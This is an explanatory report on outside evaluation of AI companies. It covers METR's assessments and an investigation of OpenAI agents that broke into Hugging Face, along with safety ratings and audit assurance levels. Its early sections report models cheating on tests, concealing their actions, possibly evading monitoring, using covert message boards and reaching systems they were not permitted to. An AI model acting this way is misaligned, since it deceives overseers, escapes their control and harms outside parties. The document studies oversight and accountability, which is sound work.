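In the 2025 evaluation, METR had its own measurement, and OpenAI's statements helped to interpret it. Seven months later, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that METR got estimates from about 11 hours to over 270, depending on how it counted the cheating. When METR excluded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, but the plausible range ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR had no data on several of the most informative longer tasks.

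Although METR considered none of these figures robust, it concluded that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible or reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. In 2025 OpenAI's benchmark scores had supported METR's own result, but this time METR relied on those scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities instead of its own result. Anyone relying on the scores would want to know how OpenAI had counted cheating in its tests, since the way cheating was counted had changed METR's estimate more than twentyfold.

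METR was also somewhat reassured by incidents of misbehaviour that OpenAI had told it about, including attempts by the model to conceal what it had done. Because OpenAI had caught and reported these, METR thought OpenAI would probably catch something worse. But METR could learn only about incidents that OpenAI had noticed and chosen to share, which weakens this inference. METR also wrote that evaluations before release cannot confirm whether models are simply getting better at evading the monitoring, because that takes deep access to a company's internal systems.

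METR published this on 26 June 2026. According to Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, an OpenAI team had noticed in late May that an agent was using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. Another team found related activity on 27 June. OpenAI did not work out what was happening until July, after its agents had broken into another company. These events count against the idea that OpenAI would catch serious misbehaviour in time, though they have no bearing on how capable Sol was.

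METR attached the same warning to both evaluations. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published. The understanding was that they would check only for confidential material, and METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI would have had a legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight". It had given a similar warning about earlier work in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, where it said that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude.

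### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data. Hundreds of agents took part while OpenAI was testing them on hacking problems. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to its offices to find out what the agents had done and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a safety non-profit. Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, and was under contract to METR.

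METR had just published its view that outside experts investigating such an incident should be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, to trace the misbehaviour to its cause (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). The next day, 29 July, METR reached its agreement with OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how far the terms fell short of this.

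OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the set of hacking problems had contributed to the agents' behaviour, which was fair but also the question most likely to spread the blame. The agreement left out whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how their behaviour had arisen in training. It also left out the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs.

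OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day, and both Hugging Face's account and the agents' logs supported this. But the agents kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after that date, and the researchers were not there to look into that.

The researchers could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices, and at first they had two days. OpenAI then invited them back twice, for six days in all. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third they got a much fuller set, which brought the total to about 1,300. Jackson and Ford quote Greenblatt as writing that the researchers' understanding of the incident "shifted greatly" on that visit. Cotra told The New York Times, in a story that The Indian Express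 republished, that they learned how the agents had organised themselves only on their last day. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the published account would probably have been wrong about important things, and the researchers would have had no way of knowing.

Wijk and colleagues used the fuller data to check what OpenAI had handed over. They took 100 random messages that agents had sent each other, looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them, and concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. They had less evidence for OpenAI's statement that the transcripts were unredacted, and could report only that they had noticed nothing to contradict it. They also couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either, because it had locked the model away after the incident.

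The researchers took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data. Three people had six days to study 1,300 transcripts, or about 72 each per day, and the transcripts were often millions of words long. The researchers said they could not have analysed so much data in that time without AI. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the attackers, so OpenAI supplied both the evidence and the tool used to analyse it. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data when making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk told The New York Times that the analysis agents were "very credulous" and often took on the reasoning of the agents they were reading about. The researchers did not catch Sol lying,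 but they were not confident that they would have.

OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. METR's researchers could still describe the scope and terms of their work, and they stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, which METR said it had not done in the two earlier evaluations. In a footnote they explained that METR's work relies on good relationships with companies, and that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in. They said these concerns had affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but that they stood by their substantive conclusions.

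OpenAI published its own report in the same week, which drew partly on the outsiders' findings and covered the whole two months in less depth. Wijk and colleagues had not seen it before publication, and their agreement did not include checking its claims. Readers who saw the two reports appear together could easily have assumed that the independent one confirmed the company's.

### Whether this was an independent investigation

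Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, argued that OpenAI's terms had made an independent investigation impossible. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that he compared it to an air crash inquiry in which the wreckage is already gone and investigators have a few days to read thousands of pages of logs. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope". Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, told The New York Times that the outsiders had covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure probably mattered more for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem.

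David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that evaluators like METR get their access at OpenAI's discretion, so they have to weigh how hard they can press without losing it. He wanted dozens of investigators, from organisations that are not cultivating a relationship with the company, to have as much time and access as they need.

OpenAI answered that it had invited the researchers in and supported the publication of their report. A spokesperson said the collaboration "sets an important precedent for the industry" and that OpenAI would use what it learned to better support future investigations. METR partly agreed. Wijk and colleagues praised OpenAI for bringing in outsiders while its own inquiry was still under way, and for sharing more data when they asked. They said its willingness to share the broader data had greatly strengthened their report.

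METR has a reasonable defence on the narrow point. The researchers answered the seven questions, labelled their answers preliminary and published much that embarrassed OpenAI. OpenAI also kept working with METR afterwards, which is some evidence that an evaluator can publish bad news and keep its access. That evidence is weak, because outsiders cannot tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher, and the researchers acknowledge this worry in a footnote.

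The critics' objection about scope is stronger. Twelve days after the researchers published, Nolan reported that OpenAI's agents had also used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a private message board for about two months, which OpenAI had confirmed only after Reuters broke the story. OpenAI staff had told the investigators that the company's models had been improvising message boards since May, and the investigators put this in a footnote. But the agreement had excluded whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a wider pattern, so nobody independent had been asked to pursue it.

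The two sides agree more than this suggests. Jackson and Ford report that on the day the investigation came out, Cotra wrote that people shouldn't have to rely on companies volunteering to bring in outsiders or share data. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* describes an article by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, who observed that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". Arnold and Llerena want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and could still bring in experts such as METR.

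### What a disclosure is worth

METR published its five assumptions separately, so anyone who learns that one was false can work out which conclusions depended on it. A former employee or a regulator with access to OpenAI's records could check each assumption. If METR had written only that OpenAI had cooperated fully, they would have nothing specific to check. The table also shows that METR answers for its tests and reasoning, and OpenAI for its statements.

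That division holds only for people who read the table, and even for them the fifth row is much less useful than the others. It shows only that OpenAI gave METR a confidential reason to believe its forecast, so the reader has to trust METR's judgement of a statement METR has not verified.

An evaluator negotiates with the developer over how much it can disclose. For the Hugging Face report, METR could tell readers whether important redactions had been made. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions in a separate October 2026 review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. It also reports that they had not verified OpenAI's statement that it had fixed the flaws they found in its production safeguards.

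The terms for the evaluator Apollo Research, one of four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026, are better in this respect. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from talking to employees only after establishing it independently or getting a formal attestation from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so. An attestation is still a developer assurance, and a false one would mislead Apollo's readers as badly as any other false assurance, but OpenAI would have to make a specific statement in its own name.

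None of this checks the statements themselves. METR published OpenAI's assurance about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's training with a warning, but doing so added no evidence for the assurance. Somebody still had to look at the training records, and METR didn't have access to them or enough time to check them in two weeks.

Apollo may now be able to do some of that work for newer models. A team of six is due to spend four months inside OpenAI, with access to selected training data and records of changes to training. Among other things, it will test whether training gave the models an incentive to subvert their developers and whether the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. These questions closely resemble the first two assumptions in METR's table. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the four assessors will receive "some of the same internal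 resources our researchers use".

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that Apollo's access falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI will choose which of its staff Apollo may speak to, and can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons. Those are sometimes good reasons, but an outsider who hasn't seen the material can't tell when they are. Apollo has said that its two reports will list the questions it could not assess.

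## Rating a company or system from documents alone

METR and Apollo Research have at least some inside access to developers. People who rate AI companies usually have only what the companies publish, what journalists have uncovered and what the companies will tell them by e-mail. They can still learn a good deal from these sources. If the medical chatbot's maker advertises a rate below 1%, and its system card limits that rate to conversations in English, anyone who reads both can show that the advertisement omits this limit, without using the chatbot.

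An assessor working only from documents can establish what a company has said, what it has left out, and where its statements conflict with each other or with its recorded conduct. The assessor can't establish how often the company's chatbot gives dangerous advice without someone putting questions to it.

### The AI Safety Index

The best-known rating of this kind is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The fourth edition came out in July 2026 and was still the latest listed on the institute's home page in early December.

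The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks (a company's written policy for managing the gravest risks), existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability), governance, and information sharing. Staff collected evidence up to 3 June from system cards, research papers, policies, interviews and news reports. They also e-mailed the companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave letter grades in the domains they knew about. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators. It averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

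| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The scores look more exact than they are. A C+ starts at 2.3, and OpenAI, which had a C+ in the previous edition, missed it by 0.02 of a point and dropped to a C. The institute gave OpenAI a C in its table but a C+ in its text. Z.ai took fifth place from Alibaba Cloud by 0.01. Differences this small mean very little when a handful of experts judge for themselves what matters most.

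The index does contain some evidence about behaviour. In the current harms domain, the experts saw how each company's models had done on safety tests that other organisations designed, along with reports of real incidents. One expert still called this "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". Everything else depends mainly on what companies disclose. The institute says that it can't verify companies' claims, has to assume that official reports are truthful, and finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It doesn't grade how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely publish anything about it.

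### What silence shows

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all got an F for governance, largely because the experts had so little evidence. Some found "not much to evaluate", and others noted that there were also no reports of these companies retaliating against whistleblowers. An F suggests bad governance, but here it mostly reflects how little outsiders know.

A developer's silence about a safeguard is stronger evidence that it lacks the safeguard when most developers that have it say so. Suppose that 100 of 200 developers have a certain safeguard, and that no developer without it claims to have it. If 90 of the 100 disclose it, 110 developers are silent and 10 of them have the safeguard, so a silent developer has it with probability 10/110, or about 9%. If only 10 of the 100 disclose it, the probability is 90/190, or about 47%, barely below the 50% for all developers. Silence is therefore strong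 evidence that a developer lacks something developers like to advertise, such as good test results, and very weak evidence that it lacks something they keep quiet for security reasons.

The assessor may also have missed published information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. Six of the developers didn't submit a report, so the researchers searched for the information themselves and had an AI agent search separately. For each of these companies, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 8 to 17 of the 100 indicators, and 13 on average. The agent missed information the researchers had found on 8 indicators on average, and it returned irrelevant material that only an expert could weed out. The researchers were specialists who had spent weeks on the search,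 so a journalist with only an afternoon will probably miss much more.

### Promises and paperwork

A published policy is evidence of what a company has promised. The institute's experts thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but they marked the company down because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other ways. They could take this into account because the conflict had become public. If a company breaks its policy quietly, a rater working from documents will give it full credit for the policy.

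In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A criterion that a framework didn't mention got 0%, and "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". They acknowledge that this method can underrate a company that does good work but writes little about it, and overrate one that makes detailed promises and ignores them. Outsiders can't tell the two apart without an audit. They cite xAI for poor follow-through because it released its Grok 4 model without a model card after committing in its framework to share evaluation results.

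Document-based ratings also tend to favour companies that write a lot. SaferAI's earlier ratings covered everything a company had published, but Stelling and colleagues restricted theirs to the frameworks, partly because larger companies publish more. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher than the rest. In the AI Safety Index, the five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more likely to answer surveys, but answering also gives the experts more to credit, and the institute counts it as an indicator in its own right, so nobody can tell from the grades how much of the gap reflects safety.

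Disclosure can hurt a company too. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside testing related to its internal use of new models, and it admitted that the testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute then told OpenAI to evaluate such risks earlier. That was good advice, but a company that had done the same and said nothing would not have received it. Raters can reduce this unfairness by marking down companies that don't answer at least as heavily as those that disclose a problem, provided they make clear that the penalty is for not answering.

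### A week to reply

Wan and colleagues sent draft scores to all 13 companies, including those that had refused to take part, and gave them a week to respond. Many then had long e-mail exchanges or online meetings with the researchers. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on about 19 of the 100 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.7 points, from about 31 to about 41. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Some of the gain came from new disclosures and a little from the researchers applying their criteria more consistently, so the drafts weren't wrong by the full 9.7 points. Still, a rater who skips this step should expect to publish quite a few mistakes.

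A company that can respond to its rating may argue its way to a better grade. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to give companies structured chances to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. This is easier to do for the Transparency Index than for most ratings, because each point depends on whether a company has disclosed a specific fact, which anyone can check in the published reports.

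The Future of Life Institute's survey let companies volunteer information before grading, but the institute's published method has no stage for companies to check the evidence about them before the experts see it. After publication, the institute offers an e-mail address for corrections. Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the framework didn't suit its approach to developing models, which it releases for anyone to download and modify. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that "we reached out many, many times" (NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*). Having ignored those messages, Mistral has little reason to complain if the experts missed something it could have told them. But it objected to the criteria, which answering the survey wouldn't have changed.

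### Comparing one year with the next

The average score in the Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the drop alone doesn't show that the industry became much more secretive, because the test also changed. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only 9 were unchanged, and many of the changes made points harder to earn. The researchers also added four companies, all of which scored below average.

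According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), seven of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 fell and two rose. Mistral fell furthest, by 37 points, but some of that drop may reflect who wrote its report, since Mistral wrote its own in 2024 and the researchers had to write it in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports dropped from 74% to 30%, which is probably better evidence of growing reluctance than the average score. Individual facts are the clearest evidence. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

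### What the rater still owes

A rater who can't test anything can still read carefully, starting with the original documents. The AFP story on NDTV put DeepSeek fifth in the AI Safety Index and Z.ai eighth, reversing their actual positions. The same story elsewhere placed DeepSeek just behind xAI, in seventh. Anyone who copied the ranking from NDTV would have put a company with a failing grade in fifth place, though opening the scorecard takes only a minute.

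A rating also depends on the dates of the documents behind it. Stelling and colleagues gave 34% to the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The institute's experts criticised the new version for weakening a pledge to pause development. The institute's evidence ends on 3 June, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI's grade does not reflect the break-in.

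Raters should also keep what they found separate from what they infer, as in these examples.

| What the rater has | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| A policy promising outside tests before release | The company has promised outside tests | Outside testers examined this model |
| No mention of outside tests in named documents, read on a given date | The rater found no disclosure of outside tests | The company did no outside tests |
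| The company's written answer that it did none | The company says it did none | The model is unsafe |
| A promise to publish test results, and a release without them | The company broke this promise | The company ran no tests |

Finally, readers need to know enough about the method to check the result. Stelling and colleagues published a score, quotations and reasons for each of their 780 judgements, more than 100,000 words in total. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third. The Future of Life Institute publishes the evidence it gave its experts and the companies' survey answers, but keeps the individual grades confidential. Readers can check the facts but not how the experts turned them into grades. For example, one indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which is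 really a question about policy. Readers can't find out how much weight the experts gave it. The institute could publish the range of grades in each domain without naming who gave them.

### Grades without tests

Critics of these ratings can point to how people read them. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, presented Anthropic's C+ as independent experts' judgment that it is the safest AI company in the world. The experts had compared nine companies' disclosures and policies, with some test results, and found all nine inadequate. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) was more careful, treating the same grades as raising questions about the companies' governance and safety controls.

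A company's grade can also be a poor guide to its individual models. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published tests of how AI models behave when they carry out tasks on their own (iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*). OpenAI and Anthropic models cheated least, which fits the order of the index. But Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, even though Google DeepMind got a C on the index and xAI failed it. Two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they were processing.

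The institute's own findings also support the critics. It concluded that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI make reassuring public statements that diverge from what their companies do. Stated commitments are therefore an unreliable guide to safety practice, yet much of a document-based grade has to rest on them.

The main defence of rating from documents alone is that outsiders often have no alternative, since a company could otherwise escape criticism by refusing access. Ratings also get companies to disclose more. After the Transparency Index asked companies for reports in 2024, they published new information on 16.6 indicators on average. Cumming (2025) made the same argument for the institute's survey, which five companies had joined for the first time, in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's announcement of its previous edition.

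Testing a model can't answer some questions, such as who at Google DeepMind has the power to stop a release. The institute's experts looked for the answer in the company's published framework and couldn't find it. They also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with that finding, which readers can check by comparing the old policies with the new ones.

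This defence justifies publishing what the documents show, and even ranking companies by how much they disclose, as the Transparency Index does. It gives much less support to averaging everything into one letter grade for "safety". A legislator who wants to know whether voluntary pledges last can use the finding about pauses directly. A clinic choosing a chatbot would learn more from fifty test conversations than from a C+.

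## Wording the report and correcting it

If someone holds fifty test conversations with a medical chatbot and all of them go well, she would be claiming far more than she knows if she wrote "we tested the chatbot and found it safe". The easiest way to avoid this is to begin with a record of the work and write the conclusion from it.

She first lists what she did, in plain verbs and with quantities: for example, that she asked 50 questions in English on 3 October, read the maker's system card, and e-mailed the maker four questions, of which it answered two. She then looks for the item on the list that supports each claim in her draft. If a claim comes from her own test, she limits it to the version and kind of question she tested. If it comes from the maker, she names the maker in the same sentence. If nothing on the list supports it, she deletes it. Last, she checks that she uses "verified",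 "reviewed" or "audited" only where she did the kind of work the word implies.

The word "audited" causes the most trouble. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing whole AI systems, found that more than half of the documents it covered gave the auditor no explicit role, and that about two-thirds of the audits were only concepts or proposals. It concluded that such audits look more like evaluations than formal audits. An assessor with no agreed criteria to check against should call her work an evaluation.

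### "In our opinion" and "nothing came to our attention"

Accountants word their reports differently depending on how much checking they did. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), sets the main international rules for checking things other than past accounts, such as a company's carbon emissions. Many countries adopt the IAASB's standards.

For reasonable assurance, the assessor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then gives a positive opinion, such as "In our opinion, the emissions figure is correct in all material respects." An error is material if it could change what a reader decides. For limited assurance, the assessor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and writes something like "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the figure is materially wrong." She must also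 summarise her work and warn readers that it gives them substantially less assurance than a reasonable assurance report would.

The weaker sentence is mostly about the assessor, and it can be true even if the figure is badly wrong, because her work may have been too limited to reveal the error. Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 2% of conversations, twice the rate its maker claims. An assessor who holds 50 test conversations will see no dangerous advice about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰), and could then truthfully write that nothing came to her attention. Readers need to know that she held only 50 conversations to see how little this means.

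Even the stronger form of wording ties the opinion to the work done. In IRBA's *Illustrative auditor's report on selected key performance indicators*, a model report from South Africa's audit regulator, the auditor gives an opinion "based on the procedures we have performed and the evidence we have obtained".

Limited assurance may also be too weak to be worth giving. *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, from the Australian standard-setter AUASB, says that the assurance readers need depends on how much a wrong conclusion could harm them, and that in some cases only reasonable assurance is enough. Advice about chest pain is probably such a case. The assessor can still publish her fifty results, but she shouldn't present them as assurance that the chatbot is safe.

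One report can contain both kinds of conclusion. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) includes a model report that combines them. A chatbot auditor with plenty of evidence about English and little about Spanish could give an opinion on English and limited assurance on Spanish, if she keeps the two separate in both the summary and the body.

### When the assessor could not see enough

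A scope limitation is something the assessor needed to examine but could not. What she should write in the report depends on how much of her conclusion the missing evidence could undermine.

If the gap could hide a material error, but only in one part of the subject, the auditor gives a qualified conclusion. For example, if the maker hands over complete logs for every language except Spanish, she can give her opinion "except for the possible effects" of whatever the Spanish logs contain. If the gap could undermine the whole conclusion, she must refuse to give one, which accountants call a disclaimer. She would have to do this if the maker let her see only conversations that its own staff had picked, because she would have no basis for any overall rate.

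Declining to give a conclusion is different from giving an unfavorable one. If the auditor gets all the logs and finds a rate of 6%, she should say that the maker's figure is wrong. She must not spare the maker by claiming that she couldn't form a view.

AI ratings often blur this distinction, as when companies got an F for governance largely because the experts had so little to read. The prototype in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) has a separate rating for each case. The lowest of its four ratings is "Inadequate access to perform the evaluation", and the next is for systems that the assessor could examine but that fell short of baseline industry expectations. But if lack of access leaves even one subcategory unrated, the whole system gets the lowest rating. A qualified opinion would preserve the rest of the assessor's work. The prototype's rule also gives a company that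 has withheld one document no reason to hand over the others.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason. They cite accounting standards as precedent, though under those standards a refusal mostly leads the auditor to decline to give an opinion. An assessor who draws an adverse inference should report the refusal separately, so that readers who disagree with the inference can still use the fact.

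### Four levels for AI audits

Brundage and colleagues have adapted these ideas to the companies that build the most capable AI. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how confident an auditor is in a conclusion. They don't rate the company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor still takes on trust | What the auditor might conclude |
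|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of one system, its written reasoning and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | In three weeks of testing, we found no evidence that this system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; a partial view inside the models, samples of training logs, full safety arguments, interviews across the company | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | We reproduced the company's own tests, and it followed its release procedure for this system |
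| AAL-3, high | Several years; a full view inside every model and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | There were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, inspections of hardware, unannounced visits, several independent teams | That nobody has a way of cheating unknown to the designers of the checks | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

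They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 for all developers of leading models and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. They admit that AAL-1 work wouldn't count as an audit under some standards in other fields, so anyone who publishes an AAL-1 report should put "limited assurance" next to the word "audit".

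Much of the difference between assurance levels is how well they guard against what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor correctly assesses one part of a system but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. A chatbot's maker might run one version for the public and another for hospitals, with weaker filters and access to patients' records. An accurate AAL-1 audit of the public version could still mislead a hospital.

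The two higher levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, aren't yet feasible, mainly because an auditor has to show that nothing is missing. Somebody can switch off a safety feature in a moment or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick, and she can't easily prove that nobody did. She also has to keep checking, and the evidence she needs is often what the company most wants to keep secret. Cryptography might let a company prove facts about a model without revealing it, but as of January 2026 researchers had tried one promising method only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues thought then that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if heavy investment began soon.

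Outside work has deepened since then, but mostly towards AAL-2. Apollo Research's four months inside OpenAI are long enough for that level, but Apollo can't freely sample opinion across the company because OpenAI chooses the interviewees. The terms also differ among OpenAI's four assessors, so "independently assessed" could mean something different for each. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed, and the non-profit Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. AVERI, the institute Brundage founded, plans audit pilots but isn't trying to become an auditor, as Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI*.

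Two recent papers suggest that the levels measure some of the wrong things or leave out others that matter. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access to a model's internal workings, the number of questions they could ask and their computing power. More questions and computing power helped more than deeper access when the auditors measured whether a model treated two groups differently. Deeper access was decisive for catching a developer who had swapped in the model's answer to a different question. These were simulations with known right answers, mostly on small models, so they don't show how to audit a company, but they suggest that an auditor checking a chatbot's rate of dangerous advice should ask for more conversations before asking for access to the model's internal workings.

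The other paper, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), calls the audits proposed for AAL-2 and above the most expansive in the literature, but points out that nobody has proposed auditing how well a company's staff understand their own systems. This gap matters more as AI does more of the research.

Even an auditor with enough access to assess a whole company may lack reliable ways to reach a conclusion about it. Anka Reuel, one of Brundage's co-authors, told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that widening an evaluation from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds more and more sources of variation, which she called "a mess."

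### One claim in four versions

The publisher's original sentence was "This chatbot gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1% of conversations." What the publisher should print depends on how much checking it did.

A reviewer who has only the maker's word can write, "The maker reports dangerous advice in fewer than 1% of English conversations. We have not seen its data or tested the chatbot."

An organization that has studied the maker's documents can also report what they contain and omit: "We read the maker's March 2026 system card. The 1% figure covers only English, and the card does not identify who judged the answers. We did not test the chatbot." It can't say that the maker ran its test properly, because it has seen only the documents.

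After a small test, it can write: "On 3 October 2026 we asked version 4.2 fifty questions in English, and our clinician judged none of the answers dangerous. If 6% of its answers were dangerous, we would probably have found at least one, but the test was too small to confirm the maker's figure of 1%." This is the first version with evidence from outside the company, though it is the least suited to advertising.

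After a full audit, an auditor can write: "In our opinion, version 4.2 gave dangerous advice in fewer than 1% of patients' conversations between July and September 2026." She might have drawn 2,000 conversations at random from the logs in every language, had two clinicians read each one, and found nine dangerous answers. The observed rate would be 0.45%, with a 95% upper bound of about 0.8%. She would also have to check that the logs were complete, perhaps by comparing them with the maker's billing records. At $15 a reading, the clinicians alone would cost $60,000, compared with $750 for the fifty questions.

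The words "fewer than 1%" appear in both the version that requires the least checking and the one that requires the most. Anyone who copies the first version but drops "the maker reports" turns it into something close to an audit opinion.

### What readers need to know

Six facts let a reader judge how far to rely on a report. The right-hand column shows whether *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), also asks for each one. The Canadian AI Safety Institute wrote that guidance. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as a case for maximum transparency.

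| What to tell readers | Example for the chatbot | In the Canadian guidance? |
|---|---|---|
| What the assessor tested, and how | 50 questions in English, which a nurse wrote and a clinician graded | Yes, in more detail |
| The version and settings | Version 4.2, on the public website, 3 October 2026 | Yes |
| What the assessor accepted without checking | The maker's statement that every patient gets this version | No |
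| Who paid, and who chose the assessor | The publisher paid the clinician; the maker gave free access | Partly, as a conflict of interest |
| Who could remove or change text, and whether they did | The maker could remove trade secrets, and removed one paragraph about its filters | No |
| When the conclusion lapses | When the maker changes the model or its instructions, and on 3 April 2027 at the latest | No |

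The Canadian guidance is better on statistics. For example, an evaluator whose model gets 83 of 100 questions right should report a 95% range of 74% to 89%, so that readers don't assume a rival scoring 87 is better. Evaluators should also disclose how far people checked any automated grading.

It also asks evaluators to withhold some things, such as instructions for defeating a model's safeguards or test questions that developers could train on. This limit is sensible, but readers should know whether the evaluator left something out for public safety or the developer removed it for its own reasons.

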